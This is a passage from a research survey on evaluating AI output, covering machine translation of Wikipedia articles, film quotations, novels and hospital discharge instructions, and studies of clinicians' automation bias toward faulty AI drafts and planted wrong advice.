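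Knowing an audience also doesn't mean always deferring to it. Elswah and colleagues warn that rules based on local norms can silence people who want to challenge those norms, such as gay people in a country where most people disapprove of homosexuality. A panel can report that a post would offend most readers, but that doesn't settle whether the platform should remove it. JamiiForums uses its local knowledge partly to resist the government. A team member told CDT that it refuses some official removal requests because its staff understand why officials made them.

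### Greenlandic Wikipedia

Panels are impossible if nobody from the audience is available. Greenlandic has roughly 60,000 speakers, but only one or two Greenlanders contributed to the Greenlandic Wikipedia in two decades. Most articles were short or unintelligible. Other people had filled the site with machine translations, first from experimental Greenlandic systems and later from tools such as Google Translate.

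The Wikimedia committee that oversees language editions accepted a proposal to close Greenlandic Wikipedia. One reason, given in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, was that machine-made nonsense could misrepresent the language.

One article on the Greenlandic Wikipedia gave the population of Canada as 41, according to MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*. Anyone who could read Greenlandic would have noticed the error, even without special knowledge of Canada or Greenlandic culture. But almost none of the people who added articles could read the language, so they had no way to tell a good machine translation from gibberish.

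Other small editions have similar problems. Volunteers working on Wikipedia in four African languages told MIT Technology Review that an estimated 40% to 60% of the articles were uncorrected machine translations. An uncorrected translation is not necessarily bad. But developers train AI models on Wikipedia, and in a language with little other text online, bad articles can make the next translation system worse. When nobody who reads the language can check a text, it may be better to publish nothing than to publish a machine translation.

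### Film quotations that only the audience recognises

Even a reviewer who reads both languages well may not realise that a line needs special care. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (Zamaraeva, Martínez and Gómez-Rodríguez, 2026) examines quotations from five Soviet comedies that Russian speakers still use as jokes in everyday conversation. It uses the 71 most popular quotations from a blogger's polls of followers, in which 264 to 530 people per film named their favourite lines.

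Many of these lines look ordinary. In *The Diamond Arm*, 55 of the 1,429 subtitle entries contained part of a popular quotation. When an AI model rated how hard each entry would be to translate, its 55 highest-rated entries included only about three of them, compared with about two expected by chance. Two other automatic measures of difficulty did no better than chance overall. The lines are hard to translate because the audience remembers them from the film, which can't be detected from the wording.

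Models that searched the web did much better. Across the five films, Claude Opus 5.5 found 58 of the 71 quotations and correctly explained what made 47 of them work. GPT-6 Sol found 53 and explained 40. The older GPT-5.2 found 29 and explained 17.

The researchers also tested what happened when a person supplied the missing knowledge. For each quotation, an AI model drafted a short explanation of the joke, and one of the researchers corrected it until it was accurate and specific. The translation models received these explanations before translating. The explanations and the work on reference translations together took each researcher less than a working day per film.

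One joke depends on a cheap, ordinary aubergine spread that Russians call "aubergine caviar". At a tsar's banquet, black and red caviar are piled high, while the aubergine spread appears as a rare foreign delicacy. The literal translation, "caviar", ruins the joke because English speakers will imagine another expensive kind of caviar. GPT-6 Sol and Opus 5.5 always used the word when they weren't warned about this, and never when they were.

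The first author, a native Russian speaker and former professional translator, then marked errors in the translations without knowing which instructions had produced them. Weighting each film by its number of quotations, and counting five minor errors as one major error, gives these approximate results:

| Help given to the model | GPT-6 Sol: major errors per 100 quotations | Claude Opus 5.5: major errors per 100 quotations |
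|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 30 |
| The model's own web search | 24 | 14 |
| A list of the quotations | 20 | 15 |
| The list and the approved explanations | 7 | 8 |

The explanations removed almost three-quarters of the errors. Cultural expertise can therefore be more useful before translation than after it, because the same explanations can guide every later version.

These scores come from one translation per condition and a single judge, who had also approved the explanations. The judge may therefore have favoured translations that followed them, but sometimes marked such translations down. On one film, GPT-5.2 did worst when it had the explanations, partly because it turned a sarcastic remark into a direct insult.

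A more serious gap is that no panel of English-speaking viewers saw the subtitles. The judge knew why Russians laugh, but the translations were meant for people who had never heard the lines. In one scene, a character mockingly calls a man with a bandaged eye "Kutuzov", after a Russian general who was blind in one eye. Opus 5.5 changed the name to "Nelson", and the judge accepted this as effective. British viewers may well get the joke, but many Americans may not know that Nelson was also blind in one eye. Zamaraeva and colleagues used hundreds of people to choose the lines. Even a small panel of viewers could have tested whether the English versions were funny.

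### Fifteen translated novels

Novels have a clearer audience, because publishers want people to enjoy reading them. In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) asked 15 keen readers to compare human and machine translations of 15 recent novels from French, Polish and Japanese into English. Published translators produced the human versions, while AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 produced the machine versions by translating the text, criticising it and revising it.

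For each book, two people read about 8,000 words from the opening in one version and then in the other, without knowing which was which, and chose the one they would rather continue. At least a day later, they compared the same text side by side in passages of about 300 words.

Readers preferred the human translation in 522 of 772 comparisons of passages (68%) and in 19 of 30 comparisons of whole excerpts (63%). Only the first result was statistically significant. The two shares are similar, so the difference in significance probably comes more from the number of comparisons than from how people read. With 30 comparisons, the true share could plausibly be from 44% to 80%.

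Readers preferred the machine translations to the human translations in about a third of the passages, and in 88% of those from one novel. But the machine translations were less consistent in quality than the human ones. Readers marked 101 words per 1,000 as poor wording in the machine versions, compared with 43 in the human versions.

Readers could not reliably tell which version was the machine translation. After reading both excerpts, they identified it in 17 of 30 cases, close to the 15 expected from guessing. Some relied on popular beliefs about AI, such as that it uses many dashes or avoids swearing. In 28 of 30 cases, they thought the version they preferred was the human one. They may have assumed the better text was human, or their guesses may have influenced what they liked. Either way, a publisher that wants an honest opinion should not tell its readers which version came from a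 machine.

The study also shows that one reader's verdict on a whole book is unreliable. The two readers of each book chose the same version for only 6 of the 15 books, fewer than the 7 or 8 expected by chance. They agreed on 64% of the passages, and on 80% of those where both had a strong preference. A publisher would therefore learn more by having several people compare passages and mark what they dislike than by asking one person which version is better.

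English may also be the easiest case for machines. In a small follow-up with two books, five readers compared human and machine translations into Spanish, French, Polish and Japanese. They preferred the human version in 103 of 111 passages, and four of the five correctly identified the machine translation. A Polish reader was certain after reading about a tenth of the text. Five readers are too few for a reliable figure in any of these languages, but the professional translators who marked English-Russian translations also found the human translations more fluent.

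### Whose judgement of fiction should count

The readers in that study were not literary professionals, who might have chosen differently. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon compared AI-written fiction with work by writers from leading creative writing programmes. The AI and the writers imitated the styles of 50 award-winning authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. The 159 judges, a mix of expert and lay readers, did not know who had written each excerpt.

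When the AI models had only instructions and examples, the experts strongly preferred the human writing, but lay readers had mixed views. The researchers then trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works. After that, the experts preferred the AI's writing, especially for how well it matched the author's style, and lay readers' preferences shifted in the same direction. The two groups therefore disagreed most about the weaker AI writing. Experts may notice clichés that other readers don't mind, so removing the clichés may remove much of the disagreement.

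Ferstler and colleagues found that readers were less enthusiastic about AI, but the studies differ in too many ways to compare their results. Their readers judged translations, the AI systems had no special training on each author, and the excerpts were nearly 20 times as long. Readers may tire of flaws over 30 pages that would seem minor in 450 words.

One view is that readers should decide whether a translation is good, because the book is for them. If they enjoy it and want to read on, the rhythm an expert complains about isn't a problem for them. Experts may also have professional reasons to dislike machine translation. Family caregivers have a similar claim to judge whether hospital instructions are clear, because they must follow them.

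The other answer is that experts should decide, because readers can't notice the absence of something they have never seen. The readers of the 15 novels did not see the originals, and one of them disliked a machine translation of the Polish writer Wiesław Myśliwski in which a man's "legs refuse obedience". This reader preferred the human version, in which they won't do as they're told. The human version is more natural English, but a reader who doesn't know Polish can't know whether Myśliwski's wording is plain or deliberately strange. If it is strange, the smoother translation has lost something. An expert may also recognise a habit that seems fresh in one book but would be dull in 20.

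For most publishing decisions, readers are the better judges of whether a translation is enjoyable, and several of them should read it. Only someone who knows the original language and its literature can judge whether it is still recognisably the author's book. If the readers and the expert disagree, the publisher has to decide whether enjoyment or faithfulness matters more for that title. Enjoyment might matter more for a holiday thriller, but a new translation of Proust that scholars found unrecognisable would have failed at its main purpose, even if readers loved it.

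## Hospital instructions in translation: linguists, clinicians and family caregivers compared

When a child leaves hospital, the family usually gets written instructions on which medicines to give and when to come back. A translation has to match the English, make medical sense and be clear to the parents. US rules require a qualified translator to check machine translations when accuracy is essential, but a human translation often takes days, so hospitals want to know how much of the work a machine can do.

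*Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies for artificial intelligence-enabled translation of patient discharge instructions* (Brewster, Tse and colleagues, npj Digital Medicine, October 2025) compared how linguists, clinicians and family caregivers rated the same translations. Physicians at a US children's hospital had written the 20 original instructions in English, averaging 75 words each. The study used three translations of each instruction into Arabic, Armenian, Bengali, simplified Chinese, Somali and Spanish. ChatGPT-4o produced one from a short prompt, a professional linguist wrote another from scratch, and a different linguist edited ChatGPT's version to make the third.

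The 42 raters were 12 professional linguists, 16 doctors and nurses, and 14 caregivers recruited through family advisory committees, with six to eight people for each language. All were bilingual and saw the English beside each translation, but did not know who had produced the translation. They scored meaning, severity (the risk of clinical harm) and overall quality from 1 to 5, with 5 the best score, so a 5 for severity meant the least risk. Only the linguists also scored adequacy and fluency.

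### Post-editing compared with professional translation

| Language | ChatGPT-4o alone, compared with professional | Post-edited, compared with professional (overall quality) | Minutes per text: post-editing / from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | generally lower | similar | 3.5 / 18.0 |
| Armenian | much lower (2.4 against 3.6 overall) | higher (3.9 against 3.6) | 11.2 / 13.0 |
| Bengali | similar (3.6 against 3.5 overall) | higher | 7.5 / 13.5 |
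| Simplified Chinese | generally lower | similar | 7.4 / 18.8 |
| Somali | much lower | similar | 3.9 / 21.0 |
| Spanish | similar | higher | 9.0 / 16.5 |

Post-editing matched or beat professional translation on overall quality in all six languages. Raters preferred the post-edited version in 46.5% of comparisons and the professional one in 28.4%. Somali was the exception, with 42.5% preferring the professional version and 38.3% the post-edited one. In Armenian, only 5% preferred ChatGPT's unedited translation.

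Some of the gains are small. The Armenian gain over professional translation was 0.3 points, and because different linguists did the two jobs, it may reflect a difference in their skill. The researchers also made many comparisons without correcting for the chance that a few would look significant by luck. And professional translation was not very hard to beat, since it averaged only 3.5 overall in Bengali and 3.6 in Armenian.

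The evidence for time savings is more convincing. Post-editing took 7.1 minutes on average, compared with 16.8 for translating from scratch. These figures exclude administration and queueing, which may account for most of the delay families experience. In Armenian, the difference was too small to be statistically significant, probably because ChatGPT's draft needed so much repair.

ChatGPT's Somali output was among its worst, yet post-editing it took only 3.9 minutes, about a third of the time spent on Armenian. Linguists rated the post-edited Somali lower than the professional version for adequacy and fluency. The post-editing may have been too quick, leaving in sentences that needed rewriting. But speed alone doesn't prove this, because the Arabic post-editing was even faster and the result was similar in overall quality to professional translation.

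### How far the raters agreed

The article's main results average the three groups' scores and leave the separate scores to a supplement, so the averages can't show whether a caregiver objected to something that a linguist accepted. Agreement between individual raters was moderate in five languages (0.50 to 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect) and good in Armenian (0.77). Raters probably agreed more on Armenian because the gap between the best and worst versions was so wide.

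The Somali scores may reflect a difference between the groups. Linguists found weaknesses in the adequacy and fluency of the post-edited text, but it scored about the same as the professional translation on meaning, severity and overall quality, which all three groups rated. Brewster and colleagues suggest that linguists may care more about wording, while clinicians and caregivers care more about whether the clinical message is preserved. The scores are consistent with that explanation, but the averages include the linguists' own ratings.

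Two other hospital studies allow a more direct comparison. In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, two medical interpreters and two Spanish-speaking physicians scored 100 translations by Claude Sonnet 3.5. The two professions' average scores differed by at most 0.1 on every measure. However, every average was at least 4.8 out of 5, which left little room for the two groups to differ. The one translation flagged for regional vocabulary used *conmoción cerebral*, an accepted term for "concussion".

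In *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*, Taira, Kreger and colleagues (2021) asked volunteers who were native speakers, but did not work in healthcare or translation, to review the translations. They judged 6% of the Spanish translations and 18% of the Chinese ones to be inaccurate. Professional translators in an earlier study had found 8% and 19%. The two studies used different instructions, and the later one had only five Spanish speakers and three Chinese speakers, so the similarity could be partly luck. Still, the results suggest that an ordinary bilingual reader can spot a badly wrong translation, such as one that told Armenian patients to take an "anti-tank missile" for pain instead of ibuprofen.

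### One wrong dose and three reviewers

A wrong dose in a translation is harder to spot than an absurd word such as "missile". In an invented example, a doctor writes "Give amoxicillin 250 mg twice daily for 7 days", and the Spanish translation says *una vez al día*, once a day. The Spanish is grammatically correct, but a child whose parents follow it will get half the prescribed antibiotic.

A linguist who sees only the Spanish will miss the error, like the proofreader with the paracetamol line, but one who also has the English should catch it at once.

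A clinician who reads Spanish has a better chance than the linguist of catching the error without the English, but only if the text names the illness. Doctors commonly prescribe amoxicillin once a day for strep throat and twice a day for an ear infection, so a once-daily dose may make the clinician suspicious if the page mentions an ear infection. With the English, the clinician can also judge how urgently somebody needs to phone the family.

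A bilingual caregiver who compares both texts can find the error as easily as the linguist. A caregiver with only the Spanish would probably follow it, unless the label on the bottle said something different. But the caregiver may ask how many millilitres to measure in the syringe for a 250 mg dose, which the other two miss. The English doesn't say either, so a linguist would call the translation faithful, and a clinician may be too used to milligrams to notice the omission.

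A caregiver and a doctor can also catch a dosing error together that neither could catch alone. Taira and colleagues had each volunteer explain in English what the translated instruction said, and a doctor or nurse practitioner then judged how dangerous any misunderstanding would be. If a caregiver read the Spanish and reported "give it once a day", a doctor who had ordered two doses a day would notice the mistake without knowing Spanish.

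A machine can translate the instructions back into English for clinicians who can't read the translation. Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, tested this with 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. One of the study's 28 sentences told a patient to take one antibiotic twice a day and another four times a day, and bilingual physicians had rated its Chinese translation as highly risky. Of the physicians who saw a back-translation, 94% correctly withheld the Chinese version, compared with 53% of those who saw only an automatic quality label.

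However, back-translation did not significantly improve the physicians' decisions across the full set of sentences when the researchers weighted each decision by the physician's confidence. Back-translation can also hide an error, because the second translation may happen to restore the right meaning.

### From Spanish to Somali

How much a reviewer has to do depends heavily on the language. Martos and colleagues, whose Seattle study the "test tube" and "poetry" errors came from, counted the sections with an error that could delay or impair care or harm the patient. They tested Microsoft's Azure translator, a specialised translation system, not a large language model.

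| Language | Machine translation: sections with a clinically important error | Professional translation: sections with a clinically important error |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% |

Somali machine translations nearly always need correcting, so there is no point in paying someone to decide whether they do. The hospital needs a translator who can rewrite them. In Spanish, most sections are fine, and the reviewer's job is to find the few that aren't. But families receive whole documents, and eight of the 34 Spanish machine translations (24%) contained at least one important error, compared with four of the professional ones (12%), a difference that could be due to chance.

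One in five professionally translated Chinese sections also had an error that the raters considered clinically important. Either professional translation is riskier than hospitals assume, or the raters were strict, or both.

*Performance of ChatGPT and Google Translate for Pediatric Discharge Instruction Translation* (Brewster, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) compared the two tools with professional translators on 20 standardised instructions. For Spanish and Brazilian Portuguese, both tools scored about as well as the professionals. In Haitian Creole, 33.3% of ChatGPT's translations and 23.3% of Google's contained a potentially significant clinical error, compared with 8.3% of the professional ones. Raters preferred the professional version 48.3% of the time in Haitian Creole and 15% in Spanish.

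The raters in the 2024 study were eight native-speaking medics without translation qualifications, according to *Use of AI to enhance written information in paediatric settings*, a commentary by O'Sullivan, Gaddum and Lee (2024). The medics were well placed to judge clinical harm, but may have been more forgiving about language than translators would have been.

*Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation* (Kong, Fernandez and colleagues, BMJ Quality & Safety, 2025) found that ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate translated at least 90% of sentences correctly into Spanish and Chinese but did less well in Russian. The potential for clinical harm was 6% or less. At 90% accuracy per sentence, only about 35% of ten-sentence instructions would be free of errors if errors were independent (0.9 to the power of 10), although in practice errors tend to cluster in difficult texts.

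These Chinese results look much better than the Seattle ones. The studies used different tools, and each Seattle section was 30 to 80 words long, which leaves more room for an error than a single sentence does. The Seattle raters also counted anything that might delay care. A hospital that took its error rate from one of these studies could therefore badly misjudge its own translations.

Wu and colleagues had hospital translators score translations of four emergency department instructions. For Albanian, ChatGPT-4 averaged 3.75 out of 5 and Google Translate 3.19. For Vietnamese, both averaged 3.69 and the translator found nothing harmful, whereas the Seattle raters found important errors in 41% of Vietnamese sections. With four instructions and one translator per language, Wu and colleagues' study is too small to show which result is more typical.

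The translators' comments are more useful than their scores. They wanted medicine names left in English so that patients could identify them at an American pharmacy. They also objected when Google replaced an English medical acronym with the correct Portuguese one, because Brazilian patients would not recognise it. A reviewer who only compared the texts for accuracy might approve both translations. In the Albanian instructions about bleeding in pregnancy, ChatGPT-4 dropped "fetal" from "fetal heart rate", yet the translator rated none of its output as potentially harmful. An obstetrician might have been more concerned about the omission.

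In some languages, the errors are obvious to anyone who can read the text, including the patient. At Harborview Medical Center in Seattle, Jue (2026) had translators work from machine-translated phrases without seeing the English. Both ChatGPT and Google Translate had produced nonsense and invented words in Amharic, Tigrinya and Somali. The experiment was small and has no published error rates.

The number of people who speak a language is a poor guide to whether AI can translate it safely. Researchers often class Bengali as underrepresented in AI training data, yet ChatGPT-4o's Bengali translations scored about as well as the professionals'. But machine translation handled the London cancer booklet badly, so the good average score for short Bengali instructions may not hold for longer texts.

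The systems in these hospital studies are at least about two years old, and newer ones have probably narrowed the gap. In *HealMed* (2026), experts gave machine-translated medical texts in eight languages an average of more than 4.7 out of 5 for accuracy, fluency and completeness. Swahili scored lowest on all three, though different experts rated each language. For Tetun, spoken in Timor-Leste, *Labadain-MedQA* (2026) reports average medical accuracy scores of 4.18 for a language model's translations and 4.53 for human ones. Neither paper tested instructions for patients.

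### Raters who did not need the translation

None of these hospital studies checked whether families gave the right dose at home or came back when they should have. The caregivers in the 2025 study also differed from many people who depend on translated instructions. They had lived in the US for almost 20 years on average, and 11 of the 14 described their English as fully professional or native. A parent who arrived last year may not know what a "primary care provider" is, even when the term is translated.

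The original instructions were also hard to read, at about a US 10th- to 12th-grade level. A faithful translation keeps that difficulty and can still get the top score for adequacy. A hospital could test whether parents who speak little English can follow the translation by asking them to use it to measure out a dose with a bottle and syringe.

<!-- Editor: the researcher's note on S6 asks you to confirm use of that copy of the article; this section relies on it. -->

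## Why experts approve faulty output

A Spanish-speaking doctor can know how often a child should take amoxicillin and still approve a translation that gives the wrong interval. Training lets doctors recognise such an error, but a busy doctor who trusts the system may not look for one.

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested this with 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area. Each physician read 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies and could edit the replies before "sending" them. Four of the drafts were faulty. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one misspelled a medicine's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

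Of the 20 physicians, 13 to 15 missed the error in each faulty draft, and 35% to 45% sent it without any edits. Only one physician corrected all four. The average physician missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, yet 90% found the drafts trustworthy. The detection rate of about 33% is close to the 30% assumed for the generalist in the earlier worked example and far below the expert's 70%.

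Primary care physicians know what ketoacidosis is and how to spell common medicines, so they probably missed many of these errors because they didn't check. It's less clear why they missed the error in the vaccination advice, because a physician who had not kept up with the guidance would have seen nothing wrong. The study also had no group that wrote replies without a draft, so it can't show how many physicians would have missed the ketoacidosis on their own.

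### Automation bias in diagnosis

Automation bias can lead people to follow a wrong suggestion, or to overlook a problem because the system did not point it out. *Black Box Warning* describes its history in aviation, where researchers argued that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information. It also cites a study of electrocardiograms in which clinicians accepted a machine's false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs.

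*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan, led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, that measured the effect of wrong advice from a language model. The 44 physicians in the trial had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half the physicians had access to the model's original recommendations, and the other half had access to a version in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six.

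Physicians given only sound advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given some wrong advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These averages include three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the unadjusted gap was about 23 points on the cases where one group had wrong advice.

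The researchers scored the physicians' preferred diagnosis separately. According to an entry on MedPath, a website that lists clinical trials, the most accurate diagnosis earned 18 points, a reasonable alternative 9 and a wrong one 0. The group that saw the planted errors scored 76.1% on this measure and the other group 90.5%, so the errors affected the physicians' conclusions as well as their reasoning.

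The physicians were randomly assigned to see the errors or not, so the errors almost certainly caused the drop. But the trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show that the physicians who saw the errors would have done better alone. Correct advice may have raised the comparison group's scores, in which case part of the gap would reflect the benefit of that advice rather than harm from the errors.

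The trial had no lay group either, so it can't show how much medical training protected the physicians. It also can't show whether AI training affected automation bias, because all the physicians had taken the AI course and there was no group without it for comparison. Ashoo (2026) nevertheless writes in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* that the trial found AI training made no difference.

*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared medical students who saw AI explanations with a group that saw none. Among the 111 students, misleading explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it. Wrong advice can therefore be worse than no advice, at least for beginners.

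### How much experience protects

Experienced doctors can resist wrong AI advice better than laypeople. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study by Xu and colleagues, published in Nature Medicine in August 2026, in which almost 800 people used an AI tool to diagnose skin conditions. When the tool gave fluent explanations, laypeople's accuracy rose by about 13% if the AI was right and fell by about 21% if it was wrong. Primary care physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave a convincing argument for a wrong diagnosis. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than the physicians did, which suggests that experience matters as well as knowledge.

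Radiologists in an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues were much easier to mislead. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 of them graded 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when the suggestion was wrong |
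|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A test using only correct suggestions would have shown almost no difference between these radiologists. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to grade a mammogram correctly, but they still misgraded more than half.

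It is unclear why the physicians in the skin study did so much better. Mammogram grades form a scale, so a suggestion one grade off may look reasonable, whereas two skin diseases can be quite different. The radiologists had also just seen ten correct suggestions in a row.

Medical knowledge protects doctors less when they can discover the AI's error only from patients' outcomes. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, had 105 physicians treat 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system labelled half the patients as having high sensitivity to a drug and the other half as having low sensitivity. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

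The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. They then rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, though the correct rating for both was 50. Their own choices helped hide the error. At those treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 48% of the others, only because more of them got the drug. Anonymous internet users had made the same mistake in an earlier study.

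### Anchoring on a draft

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. When a parent writes about a vomiting child, a doctor replying without a draft has to ask what might be wrong. If the AI has already drafted a reply about a stomach bug, the doctor may only ask whether it sounds reasonable, which it does. Biro and Ratwani suggest in *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare* that seeing an expected diagnosis from the AI makes it harder to consider less likely ones.

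Crowd workers also stay close to an AI's suggestions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) asked 410 people to label excerpts from community conversations in New York and Boston by theme, such as vaccine hesitancy or housing affordability. Some saw a language model's suggested labels and others saw none. The majority's labels were closer to the model's among workers who had seen its suggestions.

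Carelessness doesn't explain this well. Workers failed 11.6% of the basic comprehension checks, and the suggestions didn't significantly change that rate. The suggestions didn't save time either, although workers who received them generally reported understanding the task better. Many excerpts had several defensible labels, so a worker could accept the model's choice without making an obvious mistake.

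Anchoring can also distort measurements of the AI. When Schroeder and colleagues treated the workers' labels as the right answers, the model scored significantly better if the workers had seen its suggestions. For the same reason, a company that estimates its AI's error rate from how often reviewers correct it will probably underestimate it.

Clinicians in the skin study also deferred to the AI more if they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement.

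### Fluent and plausible wording

A fluent draft gives an expert fewer reasons to stop and check. But *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that directly tested whether fluent wording increases automation bias. Such a study would have to present the same wrong advice in both fluent and clumsy wording. Fluency can't be the whole explanation, because the radiologists made mistakes after seeing only a suggested grade.

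Whether experts catch an error may depend more on how plausible it looks in context than on how polished the whole text is. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial at a children's emergency department that included 58 AI-drafted documents. The doctors removed 18 of 22 unsupported additions (82%) but corrected only 6 of 22 abbreviations that the AI had expanded wrongly (27%). "MS", for example, can mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve), and either would look natural in a medical record.

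Doctors usually know the abbreviations in their own field, so the gap probably has more to do with what they noticed than with what they knew. They edited 48 of the 58 drafts, so frequent editing is weak evidence of careful checking. The errors they missed were mostly not dangerous, since raters found no seriously consequential discrepancies in the final records for physicians.

### Omissions

Omissions are especially easy to miss. Biro and Ratwani describe a test of two AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes. Physicians and researchers acted out 11 real outpatient conversations, and the scribes produced 44 drafts with 127 errors, most often omissions. The physicians took almost four and a half minutes to correct each note, even though they had just taken part in the conversation.

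Sometimes an AI draft leaves out a question it should have asked. Researchers at Dartmouth compared AI-drafted replies with what clinicians had written to patients, and *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that the AI often failed to ask follow-up questions. For example, a draft might suggest a treatment for stomach pain without asking when the pain began.

### Time pressure

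Doctors adopt these tools partly because they have too little time, and that same lack of time makes careful review difficult. Connecticut Public's *Dartmouth study finds AI can help doctors sound more empathetic* (2026) describes a family physician who gets roughly 500 patient messages a week and works until 9:30 pm. Spending two minutes on each message would take almost 17 hours a week.

Checking an answer properly can take as long as writing it. Ashoo points out that every citation in an AI's answer can be genuine and the conclusion still wrong for the patient. To catch such an error, the physician may have to read the studies and work through the argument again, which removes much of the reason for using AI.

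Time pressure can't be the only reason experts approve faulty output, however. The physicians in Qazi's trial had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, and the planted errors still lowered their scores. Reviewers with limited time should also spend more of it on the most dangerous outputs, but they may not. Ashoo describes a study in which junior clinicians caught only 15.8% of the false statements in medical information from GPT-4o, and did no better when the stakes were higher. Some of them may not have known enough to recognise the errors.

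### Rare errors

People are worse at finding things that seldom appear, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked participants to look for tools in images resembling baggage scans. Participants missed about 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but about 30% when only 1% did. Later experiments suggested that when tools are rare, people mostly become more reluctant to report one (a higher criterion) and lose little of their ability to tell whether one is present (sensitivity).

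A similar shift would make an expert reviewer miss more faulty items. If the expert in the earlier example became more reluctant to flag items, and so wrongly flagged only 1% of sound ones instead of 5%, the detection rate would fall from 70% to about 44% with no change in sensitivity. Reviewers could therefore catch a smaller share of an AI's mistakes when it makes fewer of them.

The baggage figures may not apply to text, where a reviewer has to understand a sentence and not just spot an object. Biro and colleagues suggest that their physicians became less vigilant because most drafts were sound. But they did not vary the number of faulty drafts, and four in 18 is not very rare. With real patients, errors may be rarer, but doctors may also take more care.

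### When AI advice helps experts

Experts who sometimes follow bad advice can still do better with AI than without it. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026), published in The Lancet, reports the full results of a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance.

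The Swedish trial compared radiologists with and without a working AI system, so its result reflects both the cancers that good advice helped them find and any that bad advice led them to miss. Qazi's team and Dratsch and colleagues instead deliberately supplied wrong advice to measure how people respond to it. Some Swedish radiologists may have trusted the AI too much, but if so, the benefit from its good advice outweighed the harm.

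The laypeople in the skin study show how this can happen. If their 13% gain when the AI was right and 21% loss when it was wrong are percentage points, the AI's explanations would raise their overall accuracy as long as it was wrong in fewer than about 38% of cases. In Qazi's trial, the AI was wrong in half the cases for one group.

The radiologists also had the mammograms and could form their own view. A physician reviewing a reply has the patient's message, but can easily read the reply without making their own diagnosis.

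In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed an image of the ear before seeing the AI's recommendation, then gave a final answer. Across 1,300 assessments, they corrected 384 initial errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones, for a net gain in accuracy of 26 percentage points. In 33 of those 46 cases, the clinician had initially agreed with the AI, so simple deference can't explain most of the new mistakes.

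Much of the gain came from the AI's accuracy. It was right in at least 379 of the 499 cases where the clinician had first given a different answer. Overruling the AI often did harm in this study, as the clinician's final diagnosis was then right only 32% of the time. Otology professors, the most senior group, accepted the AI's recommendation less often than junior doctors did, but were right in only 11 of the 26 cases where they rejected it.

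A reviewer therefore needs to know when to doubt the AI, and warnings can help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a coloured traffic light and an accuracy rating averaged from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than physicians who saw the recommendations alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

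The gain shows that the physicians could do better with the same faulty advice. But besides calling for attention, red lights also marked which cases to doubt, so the physicians may have looked harder or trusted the other models. The trial can't show which part of the warning worked. A green light could also make matters worse if the three models shared ChatGPT's mistake.

### When experts disagree

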